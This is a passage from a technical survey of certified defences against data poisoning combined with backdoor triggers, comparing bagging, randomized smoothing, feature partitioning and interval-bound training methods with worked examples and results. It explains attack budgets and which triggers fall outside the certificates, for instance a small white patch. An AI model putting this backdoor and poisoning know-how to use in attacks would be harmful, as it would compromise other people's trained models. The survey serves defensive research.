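With bags of 30 and 1% poisoning, τ is 0.26, and the winner needs a lead of 52 percentage points. With bags of 100, τ is 0.63, and even a unanimous vote can't be certified. The certificate is this pessimistic because it covers the worst case, in which a single poisoned example completely controls a model. Bagging also offers no protection against evasion, since every model receives the altered test input.

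Noise can limit the effect of the poison that remains. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, Rosenfeld (2020) described an ensemble trained on randomly flipped labels. A larger winning margin certifies its prediction against more label changes. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), an early attempt to certify against backdoors, found that smoothing could do so in theory but that existing additive-noise methods had limited effect.

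Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, trained a classifier on each of many noisy copies of the full training set. With Gaussian noise on both the training set and the test input, only the total Euclidean length of the corruption matters. If the adversary moves m training examples by ε_f each and the test input by ε_te, that length is √(m·ε_f² + ε_te²). For noise with standard deviation σ, the prediction is safe if the length is below

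(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

However, m can be large. Moving 1% of 60,000 images by a length of 1 each gives a combined Euclidean length of 24.5, and noise strong enough to hide that change would also hide the images.

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with noise. Bagging leaves only a few poisoned examples in each bag, and noise masks the adversary's changes to them and to the test input. The paper evaluates the method on image classification and malware detection. BagFlip's noise replaces feature values and labels at random, so its budgets limit how many values the adversary can change. This suits data with a few discrete values per feature but gives no useful certificate for a slight change to every pixel. BagFlip also treats the label as one more feature with the same set of possible values. As Rose and Oprea point out, it therefore can't certify against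 label changes in a ten-class problem with black-and-white pixels.

### Four limits

Rose and Oprea's framework from October 2026 covers all these cases with its four limits: m for the number of poisoned examples, ε_f for the feature change in each, ε_l for the label change and ε_te for the test change. The earlier defences correspond to particular choices:

| Method | Poisoned examples | Feature change in each | Label change | Test change |
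|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | up to m | unlimited | allowed | none |
| Random label flips | up to m | none | allowed | none |
| RAB | any number | limited in total | none | counts towards the same total |
| BagFlip | up to m | a number of features | treated as another feature | a number of features |
| Rose and Oprea | up to m | a distance or a number of features | separate limit | a distance or a number of features |

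The robustness region is the set of all safe combinations of the four limits. A defender can map it by fixing any three limits and searching for the largest safe value of the fourth. Rose and Oprea's algorithm does this for m.

Total variation alone isn't enough to compute the region well, because it is a poor measure when the vote is lopsided. Suppose the adversary changes only the test input, by twice the standard deviation of the noise. Then τ is 0.68, and the simple rule can't certify even a unanimous prediction. But if the losing labels have only 1% of the vote, the corruption can't raise their share to 69%. That would require an event that is rare before the corruption and very common afterwards, and no such event exists for two bell curves that overlap this much.

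Total variation belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences, all of which compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, showed how to build certificates from them. The most useful members here are the hockey-stick divergences. For each number β, let H_β be the largest amount by which the corrupted probability of any event can exceed β times its clean probability. If the losing labels have a clean share q, their share after the corruption is at most

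β·q + H_β

for every β. In the example, β = 1 gives the useless bound of 69%. With β = 14.2, H_β is 0.23, and the bound is 14% + 23% = 37%, so the prediction is safe. With exact values of H_β for all β, no method that looks only at the vote shares can certify more.

The last step is to bound the divergence when the defender both subsamples and adds noise. The defender randomizes the pair by choosing a bag and then adding noise to it, so the resulting distribution is a mixture with one component per possible bag. An f-divergence between two such mixtures is at most the average divergence between their matching components. Rose and Oprea match each clean bag with the corrupted bag drawn from the same positions in the training set. There are n^k possible bags of size k from n examples. For the kinds of noise they use, however, the bound depends only on the number s of poisoned examples in the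 bag, so there are only k + 1 cases to average over.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature in the bag and in the test input. A bag with s poisoned examples differs from its clean counterpart by a length of at most √(s·ε_f²), and the test change increases this to √(s·ε_f² + ε_te²). The average over bags is then

τ = Σ P(s) · [2Φ(√(s·ε_f² + ε_te²) / (2σ)) − 1],

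where P(s) is the binomial probability of drawing s poisoned examples in k tries. For label changes, the framework adds random label flips to the noise and includes them in the same average.

Take bags of 100 examples, 1% poisoning, ε_f = 1 and σ = 2:

| Poisoned examples in the bag | Share of bags | Largest shift, no test change | Largest shift, ε_te = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0.20 |
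| 1 | 37% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 4 or more | 2% | about 0.39 | about 0.43 |
| Average over all bags | | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Under the simple rule, the winning label needs a lead of about 30 points to withstand the poisoning alone and 54 points to withstand both attacks. Bagging without noise had a bound of 0.63 for the same poisoning. The improvement comes from assuming that the adversary can move each poisoned example only a short distance, a change that noise can mostly mask.

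### Subsampling doesn't dilute the test change

If 1% of the training data is poisoned, a bag of 100 examples contains one poisoned example on average, whether the training set has 10,000 examples or 10 million. But every model receives the full change to the test input. The next table keeps the bags and noise the same and varies both budgets.

| Share poisoned | No test change | ε_te = 1 | ε_te = 2 |
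|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Halving the bag size has nearly the same effect on the bound as halving the poisoned share, so using smaller bags is like moving up the table. Only more noise reduces the bound for the test change, which is like moving left, but the models then have to classify noisier inputs.

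The formula can be used to convert a test change into an equivalent amount of poisoning. At 1% poisoning, allowing a test change of 1 raises the bound from 0.15 to 0.27, as would increasing the poisoning rate to about 2.3%. On a training set of 60,000, a test change of 1 therefore weakens the certificate as much as about 770 additional poisoned examples, each moved by the same distance. On a training set ten times as large, with the same bags, it is equivalent to 7,700 additional examples. Without subsampling, as in RAB, it is equivalent to exactly one additional example.

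The combined bound of 0.27 is less than 0.35, the sum of the separate bounds, because independent noise makes the two changes combine like perpendicular sides of a triangle. This doesn't show that a real attacker gains less from combining the attacks, since the table gives only upper limits on the damage and a real attack may do far less.

The same asymmetry appears in work that starts from differential privacy, a property of randomised training that limits how much any one example can affect the result. Privacy researchers had long computed hockey-stick divergences for their own purposes. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, turned those calculations into certificates for combined attacks. One of their constructions combines partition voting over N blocks of training data with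 noise on the test input. If the adversary's changes reach R blocks, a randomly chosen model has probability R/N of being affected by the poisoning. The total shift is therefore at most

R/N + (1 − R/N) · τ_te,

where τ_te is the bound for the test change alone. With 100 blocks, 10 of them poisoned, and τ_te = 0.20, this gives 0.28. More blocks shrink the first term but leave τ_te as it was.

This construction needs only N trained models, and the defender can reuse them for any number of predictions. But it assumes that the poisoner controls an affected model completely. Ten changed examples, only 0.02% of a training set of 50,000, can spoil ten blocks. Rose and Oprea add that if an example's content determines its block, replacing one example can affect two blocks.

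Saxena and colleagues also certify DP-SGD, a private training method that limits each example's influence on every training step and adds noise to the step. They combine it with test-time noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The defender must train many models to estimate the vote. If the adversary can make R changes to the training set, the defender must also check R + 1 cases, one for each way of dividing R between additions and deletions.

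### Certified accuracy in experiments

Rose and Oprea's clearest result against a combined attack is on MNIST-17, the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens. They trained 10,000 models, each on a bag of 100 images drawn from the 13,007 in the training set, with noise of standard deviation 0.75 or 1.0 added to pixel values between 0 and 1. The adversary could move each poisoned image and the test image by a Euclidean distance of 1 but couldn't change labels. At 2% poisoning, their method had a certified accuracy above 45%, while RAB certified nothing beyond 0.5% poisoning.

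The difference is about what the formulas predict. At 2% poisoning, the adversary changes 260 images, and the changes have a total length of 16. A bag of 100 contains only about two of those images, and their changes together with the test change have a total length of about 1.7. After allowing for sampling error, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 RAB models with σ = 1 would cover a total length of only about 3, enough for seven poisoned images and a trigger.

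At σ = 1, the formula for τ gives 0.59, so total variation alone could not certify any prediction. With the full set of hockey-stick divergences, a prediction is safe if it wins roughly 95% of the vote.

A certified accuracy of 45% is low for a task with two possible answers. A program that always answers "one" would be right on 52% of the test images, and no attack could change its answer. The allowed trigger is also weak. Within a distance of 1, an attacker can turn a single pixel from black to white or change all 784 pixels by 3.6% of their range. A two-by-two white patch on a black background has length 2, so the certificate does not cover it. *Cert-SSB* (2025) likewise describes the earlier smoothing defences as covering only bounded trigger patterns.

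The advantage of limiting ε_f disappears quickly as the limit grows. Rose and Oprea tested this on all ten MNIST digits, with bags of 100, noise of 0.5 and no changes to the test inputs. Their certificates covered much more poisoning than plain bagging at ε_f = 1, but almost the same amount at ε_f = 2. By the formula, one retained example that has moved by 2 can shift a model's vote by 0.95, which is nearly complete control. If the adversary can make large changes to the poisoned examples, the defender is better off using small bags and adding no noise to the training features.

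Noise also lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. In the experiments without changes to test inputs, plain bagging always had the highest certified accuracy at zero poisoning. Label noise was especially harmful because the label is the only indication of what the model should learn, whereas an image has enough pixels to remain informative under some noise. Randomly changing labels improved the certificates only on tasks with two classes. On MNIST-17, strong label and feature noise extended the certificates to 3.5% poisoning by an adversary who could change both.

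The type of noise mattered less. For changes to the training images alone, Gaussian noise was usually the best choice. Uniform noise was competitive only when the limit applied to the sum of the changes to all pixels and poisoning was below 1.2%. Under the same kind of limit, Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, slightly beat Gaussian noise at 1.5% poisoning and above.

### The cost of the vote

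Training 10,000 models takes less compute than one might expect because each model sees very little data. On MNIST-17, one pass over all the bags covers a million images, the same as one pass for 77 models trained on the full set. On CIFAR-10, Rose and Oprea used 1,000 models with bags of 1,000, so one pass over all the bags equals 20 passes over the full set. The models needed 200 passes in each case. This much training would be hard to do with large networks that take a lot of compute to train even once.

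Fewer models mean weaker certificates, because the defender has to allow for sampling error in the vote. In these experiments, the chance that sampling error made any certificate in the test set wrong was at most 0.1%. When that 0.1% is divided among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models shows only that at least about 98% of all models that could be trained this way would vote the same. A defender who wants to certify an unlimited stream of inputs can't keep dividing the same 0.1% among them, and eventually has to train new models or accept a greater risk of error.

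The statistics also assume that the test input doesn't depend on which models the defender happened to train. The evader in the general definition of a combined attack sees the finished classifier. Such an evader could search for an altered input on which these particular 10,000 models vote differently from the long-run average, to which the certificate applies. (Methods that use interval bounds avoid sampling by following the training calculation itself.)

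Computing the certificate takes comparatively little time. Rose and Oprea reproduce BagFlip's certificates exactly, with a preparation time that depends on the number of features the adversary may change, whereas BagFlip's own preparation time grows with the cube of the number of features in the data. They also find that BagFlip's guarantee may be looser than necessary, because it allows for a model that uses information about which training positions went into its bag, and the real models don't use that information.

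Dividing the randomisation between small bags and strong noise is harder, and Rose and Oprea say they don't understand this trade-off very well. Their certificates also don't account for anything specific to the data and the learner, so a prediction may be much safer than its certificate indicates.

### Splitting the features instead

Voting can also cover both budgets without noise. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divides the features, rather than the training examples, among the models. In this method, called feature partition aggregation, every model trains on all the examples but sees only its own set of features, and no two sets overlap. An adversary who corrupts one feature, whether in the training data, the test input or both, can therefore change only one model's vote.

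The certificate is therefore just a count. Each changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by two, so the prediction is safe against changes to

r = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

features, with one vote subtracted from the lead first if the runner-up would win a tie. Suppose a spam filter consists of 25 models, each of which looks at different words. If 18 vote for spam and seven for legitimate, the lead is 11 and the certificate covers five words. An adversary who controls five words can change them in every training message and in the new one, and at worst the vote becomes 13 to 12.

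Hammoudeh and Lowd were considering data from several sources, such as a network of sensors. An attacker who takes over one sensor can falsify its readings in every training example and every later input. This poisons 100% of the training examples, which defeats any certificate based on the number of poisoned examples, but their method counts it as a single corrupted feature.

The certificate is also unusual in counting a feature only once when the adversary both corrupts it in training and changes it at test time. If the trigger occupies the same features as the poison, the combined attack uses up no more of the certificate than either attack alone. If the adversary poisons three features and alters four different ones at test time, the certificate has to cover seven.

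With more than two classes, some models vote for labels that have no chance of winning. Hammoudeh and Lowd use those models too by adding a run-off in which every model chooses between the two leading labels. On CIFAR-10, the run-off raised the median certificate from 11 pixels to 13.

They compared their method with randomised ablation, which hides most features of the test input at random and covers only evasion. Besides two image sets, they used Weather, where an answer counts as correct within 3°C of the true temperature, and Ames, where it must be within 15% of the house's price. The median in the table covers the whole test set and counts wrong answers as having no certificate.

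| Data | Features | Models | Median certificate, feature partition | Accuracy | Median certificate, randomised ablation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 115 | 13 | 62.4% | 10 | 64.7% |
| MNIST | 784 pixels | 60 | 12 | 87.2% | 10 | 93.1% |
| Weather | 128 | 21 | 4 | 76.1% | 1 | 75.2% |
| Ames | 352 | 21 | 3 | 65.5% | 1 | 67.2% |

The feature partition covered more features than the ablation method on every dataset, even though its guarantee extends to poisoning. With fewer models on CIFAR-10, it matched the ablation method's median of 10 pixels and had an accuracy of 75.0%, about ten points higher. It certified a CIFAR-10 image in about 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for the ablation method. Training took about ten times as long on the two image sets, although the models can train in parallel. The certificates are exact, with no allowance for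 sampling error.

With 180 models, 41.6% of CIFAR-10 test images were correctly classified and safe against changes to any 24 pixel positions. An adversary could change those positions in all 50,000 training images, altering 1.2 million pixels in total. Hammoudeh and Lowd equate RAB's certificates on CIFAR-10 to three or fewer pixels across the training and test data combined.

The main drawback is that no model receives the whole input. With 115 models on CIFAR-10, each one has to classify an image from about nine pixels. Spreading each model's pixels evenly across the image gave a certified accuracy up to 15.6 points higher than dividing them at random. If a task depends on combinations of features that are assigned to different models, no model can learn it.

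The guarantee also doesn't cover every kind of poisoning. Its main version assumes the labels don't change, although Hammoudeh and Lowd also analyse an adversary who changes them. Adding or deleting an example affects all the models at once, so the certificate for the spam filter wouldn't cover the poisoner who deleted every message containing "refinance".

Smoothing and feature partitioning protect against different triggers. Changing a two-by-two patch of a CIFAR-10 image from black to white produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 3.5, seven times the limit in Rose and Oprea's experiments on that dataset. The same patch counts as only four pixels against a feature-partition certificate. A faint pattern over the whole image can stay within Rose and Oprea's limit, but it reaches every model in the feature partition, so feature partitioning cannot certify the prediction.

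## Can all of training and prediction be bounded in one calculation?

Smoothing and voting treat training as a black box. A defender can instead carry out every arithmetic operation of training and prediction on ranges of possible values rather than single numbers. If the final range allows only one answer, no attack within the budgets can change the prediction. This requires no noise, ensemble or sampling.

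Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, were the first to do this for poisoning and evasion together. They treat training followed by prediction as a single function of the training set and the test input. The poisoner may change every feature of every training example by up to ε, and the evader may change every feature of the test input by up to ε′. Labels stay the same, and nobody adds or deletes examples. A prediction has a certificate if

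f(x′) = y for every reachable model f and every reachable test input x′,

where y is the correct label and a reachable model is one that training could produce from some permitted training set.

Checking this condition exactly is infeasible for all but tiny problems, so FullCert uses intervals that contain every reachable value and usually some unreachable ones. Its certificates are always valid, but it can fail to certify a safe prediction.

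### Two training steps by hand

In interval arithmetic, the sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and their difference is [a − d, b − c]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

A simple case is a model with one weight w that outputs 1 if wx is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The training set is a single example, x = 1 with label 1, and the poisoner can move x by up to 0.1. Training minimises ½(wx − 1)² from a starting weight of 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, so each step replaces w with w − 0.5 · (wx − 1) · x.

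In the first step wx is 0, so the gradient is −x, which lies in [−1.1, −0.9]. The new weight lies in [0.45, 0.55]. The second step starts from that interval:

1. The prediction wx is [0.45, 0.55] × [0.9, 1.1] = [0.405, 0.605].
2. The error wx − 1 is [−0.595, −0.395].
3. The gradient, which is the error times x, is [−0.655, −0.356].
4. Subtracting half the gradient from the old weight gives [0.628, 0.877].

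If the test input is 1 and the evader can move it by up to 0.1, the output lies in [0.628, 0.877] × [0.9, 1.1] = [0.565, 0.965]. This whole interval is above 0.5, so the answer 1 is certified against both attacks.

The last multiplication is where the two budgets meet. If the weight interval has centre m_w and radius r_w, and the test interval has centre m_x and radius r_x, the output can differ from m_w · m_x by at most

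|m_w| · r_x + |m_x| · r_w + r_w · r_x.

The first term comes from evasion alone and the second from poisoning alone. The third appears only when both budgets are above zero. FullCert uses this formula for matrix products because it is fast, and allows the same deviation in both directions. That would widen the output here to [0.540, 0.965].

The example also has a trade-off curve. After two steps, the certificate and the truth allow these test changes:

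| Training budget ε | Largest test change with a certificate | Largest test change that is actually safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

Interval arithmetic makes the poisoning look about four times as damaging as it is, because it does not track which numbers came from the same source. The lower end of the weight interval is calculated with x equal to 0.9 in some places and 1.1 in others, although the poisoner has to choose one value and use it throughout.

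### Why the intervals keep growing

More training makes this worse:

| Training steps | Interval for the weight | Weights that are actually reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.63 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.64 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.52 to 1.35 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.19 to 2.07 | 0.91 to 1.06 |

Lorenz and colleagues analysed this for convex losses with a single optimum. An exact calculation would converge precisely when ordinary gradient descent converges on every permitted training set. Intervals can diverge even then, for two reasons. First, subtracting one interval from another adds their radii, so the radius of a weight grows at every step by the learning rate times the radius of the gradient and can never shrink. Second, the gradients all have the same sign only until the weight interval reaches the optimum. After that they include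 both signs, and the two ends of the weight interval move apart. In the example the best weight is 1/x, which lies between 0.91 and 1.11. The weight interval first overlaps that range at step 3, and its lower end falls from step 4 on.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that training should use few steps and a small learning rate. These recommendations are in tension because a smaller learning rate requires more steps. In their tests, the learning rate had little effect on certified accuracy, which stayed between 71% and 75% for rates from 0.01 to 10.

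### What FullCert can certify

The experiments used small fully connected networks. Two-Moons is an artificial dataset of points in two interleaving half circles, with 1,000 training examples of two features each. A network trained on it from scratch had a certified accuracy of 75% with both budgets at 0.001. On handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST, with 9,831 training images and both budgets at 0.0001, certified accuracy was 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Starting from a network pretrained on 100 clean examples gave better results because less of the training was then open to attack.

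If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image are 0.004 apart, which is 39 times the MNIST budget. An attacker who had to save the poisoned images in that format therefore couldn't change them at all.

Even on Two-Moons, certified accuracy fell as the budget grew. For two-layer networks, it averaged 84% at a budget of 0.0001, 82% at 0.001, 72% at 0.01 and 37% at 0.1. At the larger budgets, whether a training run diverged depended on its starting weights.

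The running time is modest. A hundred passes through the Two-Moons data took 7.6 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for ordinary training, and one pass through the MNIST images took 2 seconds, compared with 0.38. Lorenz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to their software, which is less optimised than standard libraries.

### Limiting the number of poisoned examples

FullCert has to assume that every training example is poisoned, which is one reason its budgets are so small. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar method that also limits the number n of corrupted examples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends that method to examples that the adversary changes slightly, deletes or replaces with anything.

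Their method puts an interval around every weight, as FullCert does, but sums the gradients in each training batch more carefully. For each example, it calculates how much poisoning could increase the gradient, then adds only the n largest increases. If the attacker can replace examples arbitrarily, the replacements' gradients could be unlimited, so training has to clip each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. Replacing 100 examples in a batch of 10,000 can then directly change the average gradient by at most 2% of κ.

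The bound is still loose, because the calculation picks the n worst examples separately for each weight, whereas a real poisoner has to pick one set for all the weights. The calculation also allows n corrupted examples in every batch, since all n might land in the same one, although the guarantee covers only n in the whole training set.

The method handles much larger problems than FullCert does. On household electricity data with about two million examples, Sosnin and colleagues obtained useful limits on the prediction error of a network with 50 hidden units, even when the poisoner could slightly change every example. They also bounded the effect of corrupted labels on a steering network for self-driving cars, though they retrained only its final layers. Both experiments covered only corruption of the training data. Interval bounds typically less than doubled the training time.

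To certify a backdoor, the defender also has to put an interval around the test input, as in FullCert. Sosnin and colleagues did this for a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. They first trained it on clean data to withstand small input changes, then retrained only the last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, of which up to 10% could be poisoned. The adversary had the same distance limit in training and at test time. With no poisoning, a test change of 0.009 per pixel was enough to bring certified accuracy below 50%. With unchanged test inputs, the poisoner had to move about 500 scans per batch by more than 0.02 before certified accuracy fell below the network's accuracy before retraining. These thresholds aren't directly comparable, but test changes seem to reduce certified accuracy faster than poisoning does. That is unsurprising here, because a trigger passes through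 the whole network while the poison can affect only the last layer.

### Exact steps and exact training

Much of the looseness disappears if the calculation remembers where each number came from. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, give a small example. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and a network outputs

max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂).

The first term can be as large as 2 and the second as small as 0, so intervals give an upper limit of 2 on the output. But the output never exceeds 0. The first term reaches 2 only when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 0, and the second term is then also 2.

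MIBP-Cert writes one training step as a set of equations and solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest and largest value of each weight. The problem is "mixed-integer" because it includes yes-or-no variables for whether each unit of the network is active, and bilinear because weights multiply inputs and both can vary. The result is exact for that step, and the weight intervals can now shrink. Between steps, however, the method keeps only a separate interval for each weight, so it loses information about how the weights depend on one another.

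On Two-Moons with a budget of 0.01, MIBP-Cert had a certified accuracy of 81%, against 72% for FullCert and 69% for Abstract Gradient Training. At smaller budgets all three did about equally well. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and a budget of 0.001, MIBP-Cert had 94% and FullCert 83%. The Two-Moons comparison may slightly favour MIBP-Cert because it covers only training corruption, while the FullCert figures come from the earlier paper, where certified accuracy also allows for test changes.

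This method is far slower than FullCert. One pass through 100 Two-Moons examples took 19 seconds at the smallest budget, compared with FullCert's 0.01 seconds or so. In a separate test, increasing the number of weights from 102 to 152 raised the time for one pass from 4.8 to 27.7 seconds.

Sosnin and colleagues measured how much of the looseness arises within steps and how much between them. They trained a model with ten weights on 128 points for 14 steps and let the poisoner flip one label. The table gives the total width of the intervals for the final weights.

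| Calculation | Steps treated together | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 340 | 2 seconds |
| Exact | 1 | 199 | 5 minutes |
| Exact | 5 | 52 | 15 hours |
| Exact | all 14 | 15 | 54 minutes |

Making each step exact removes only about 40% of the width. Most of the rest comes from turning the weights back into separate intervals between steps. Treating all 14 steps together was also faster than treating five at a time, perhaps because the solver then starts from one known set of weights instead of a wide range. There were only 128 possible label flips, so Sosnin and colleagues retrained the model on every one and found that each exact limit was reached by at least one flip.

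In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) bound the outcome of training without following its steps. An extremely wide network trained with a suitable loss becomes equivalent to a support vector machine, a simpler classifier whose final state satisfies a known set of equations. Their certificate bounds every solution of those equations and covers backdoors that make limited changes to features. The computation grows with the number of labelled examples, so the method suits tasks with few labels. For networks of finite width, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

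### What a failed certificate means

After six steps in the one-weight example, the interval for the weight includes negative values, so no positive test input can be certified for the answer 1. This failure is due entirely to loose bounds, since every reachable weight is above 0.9 and the evader would have to move the test input by about 0.45 to change the answer. For the retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues describe the unpoisoned network as vulnerable to small test changes, but establishing that would take an altered scan that fools the network, not just a low certified accuracy.

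Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, settle the question on small problems. They put the poisoner's choices, every training step and the final test into one optimisation problem, whose goal is to cause as many test errors as possible. The solver keeps two numbers as it runs:

- The best solution so far is a real attack. Anyone can retrain on that poisoned dataset and get the same errors.
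- The upper limit is a certificate. No permitted attack can cause more errors than this.

Suppose the best attack found causes 7 errors on 40 test inputs and the upper limit is 12. The defender then knows that an attacker can cause 7 errors and that at least 28 answers will stay correct, but not whether a better attack could cause up to 5 more errors. If the solver runs long enough, the lower and upper limits become equal and give the exact maximum number of errors.

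The difficulty is how long that takes. Sosnin and colleagues used only linear models, on datasets of 80 to 320 training examples, and limited each problem to one hour. On 100 half-moon points, the solver proved its attack optimal only for up to five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion to choose six. With six or more flips, the upper limit was still a valid certificate, but the worst attack remained unknown. Earlier bound-based methods certified no test inputs in any of these settings, which had smaller datasets than the ones those methods were developed on.

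Sosnin and colleagues tested their formulation only on training corruption. They explain that it can include a backdoor if the test inputs become variables too. So far, then, nobody has used it to find the exact worst case of a combined attack.

The exact method also differs from the others in looking for one poisoned training set that causes the most errors overall. FullCert and Abstract Gradient Training check each test input separately, so they allow a different poisoned training set for each one, as if the poisoner knew the test input in advance. Their certified accuracy could therefore be lower than the exact method's even if their bounds were exact.

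### Certain and probable guarantees

The certificates from FullCert, Abstract Gradient Training and the mixed-integer methods hold with certainty, apart from possible rounding errors in the software, whereas smoothing certificates have a small chance of being wrong. But the first group's guarantees apply only to a training run with fixed starting weights, example order and settings such as the learning rate, so a different random start needs a new calculation. These methods do let the defender certify an ordinary model instead of replacing it with an ensemble.

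Voting copes better when the poisoner can make large changes to a few examples. On MNIST with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues found that partition voting with 3,000 models always gave stronger certificates than their intervals. The voting method took about 20 hours and theirs a few seconds. (That kind of voting is deterministic as well, so certainty isn't what separates the two approaches.)

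FullCert is best suited to an adversary that makes a tiny change to every feature of every example. Lorenz and colleagues compared it with BagFlip, which allows a few features to change completely, and found that each method did well against its own adversary but not against the other's. They consider a direct comparison impossible.

RAB, the smoothing method that limits the total Euclidean length of all changes, allows a one-way comparison with FullCert. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, moving every pixel of all 9,831 MNIST training images and the test image by 0.0001 gives a total length of only 0.28. With noise of standard deviation 1, RAB's formula certifies a prediction against changes of that length if it wins about 61% of the vote, plus a small allowance for sampling error. A smoothed classifier could therefore cover everything that FullCert's adversary can do on this task, but the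 guarantee would hold only with high probability and would require training many models on very noisy images.
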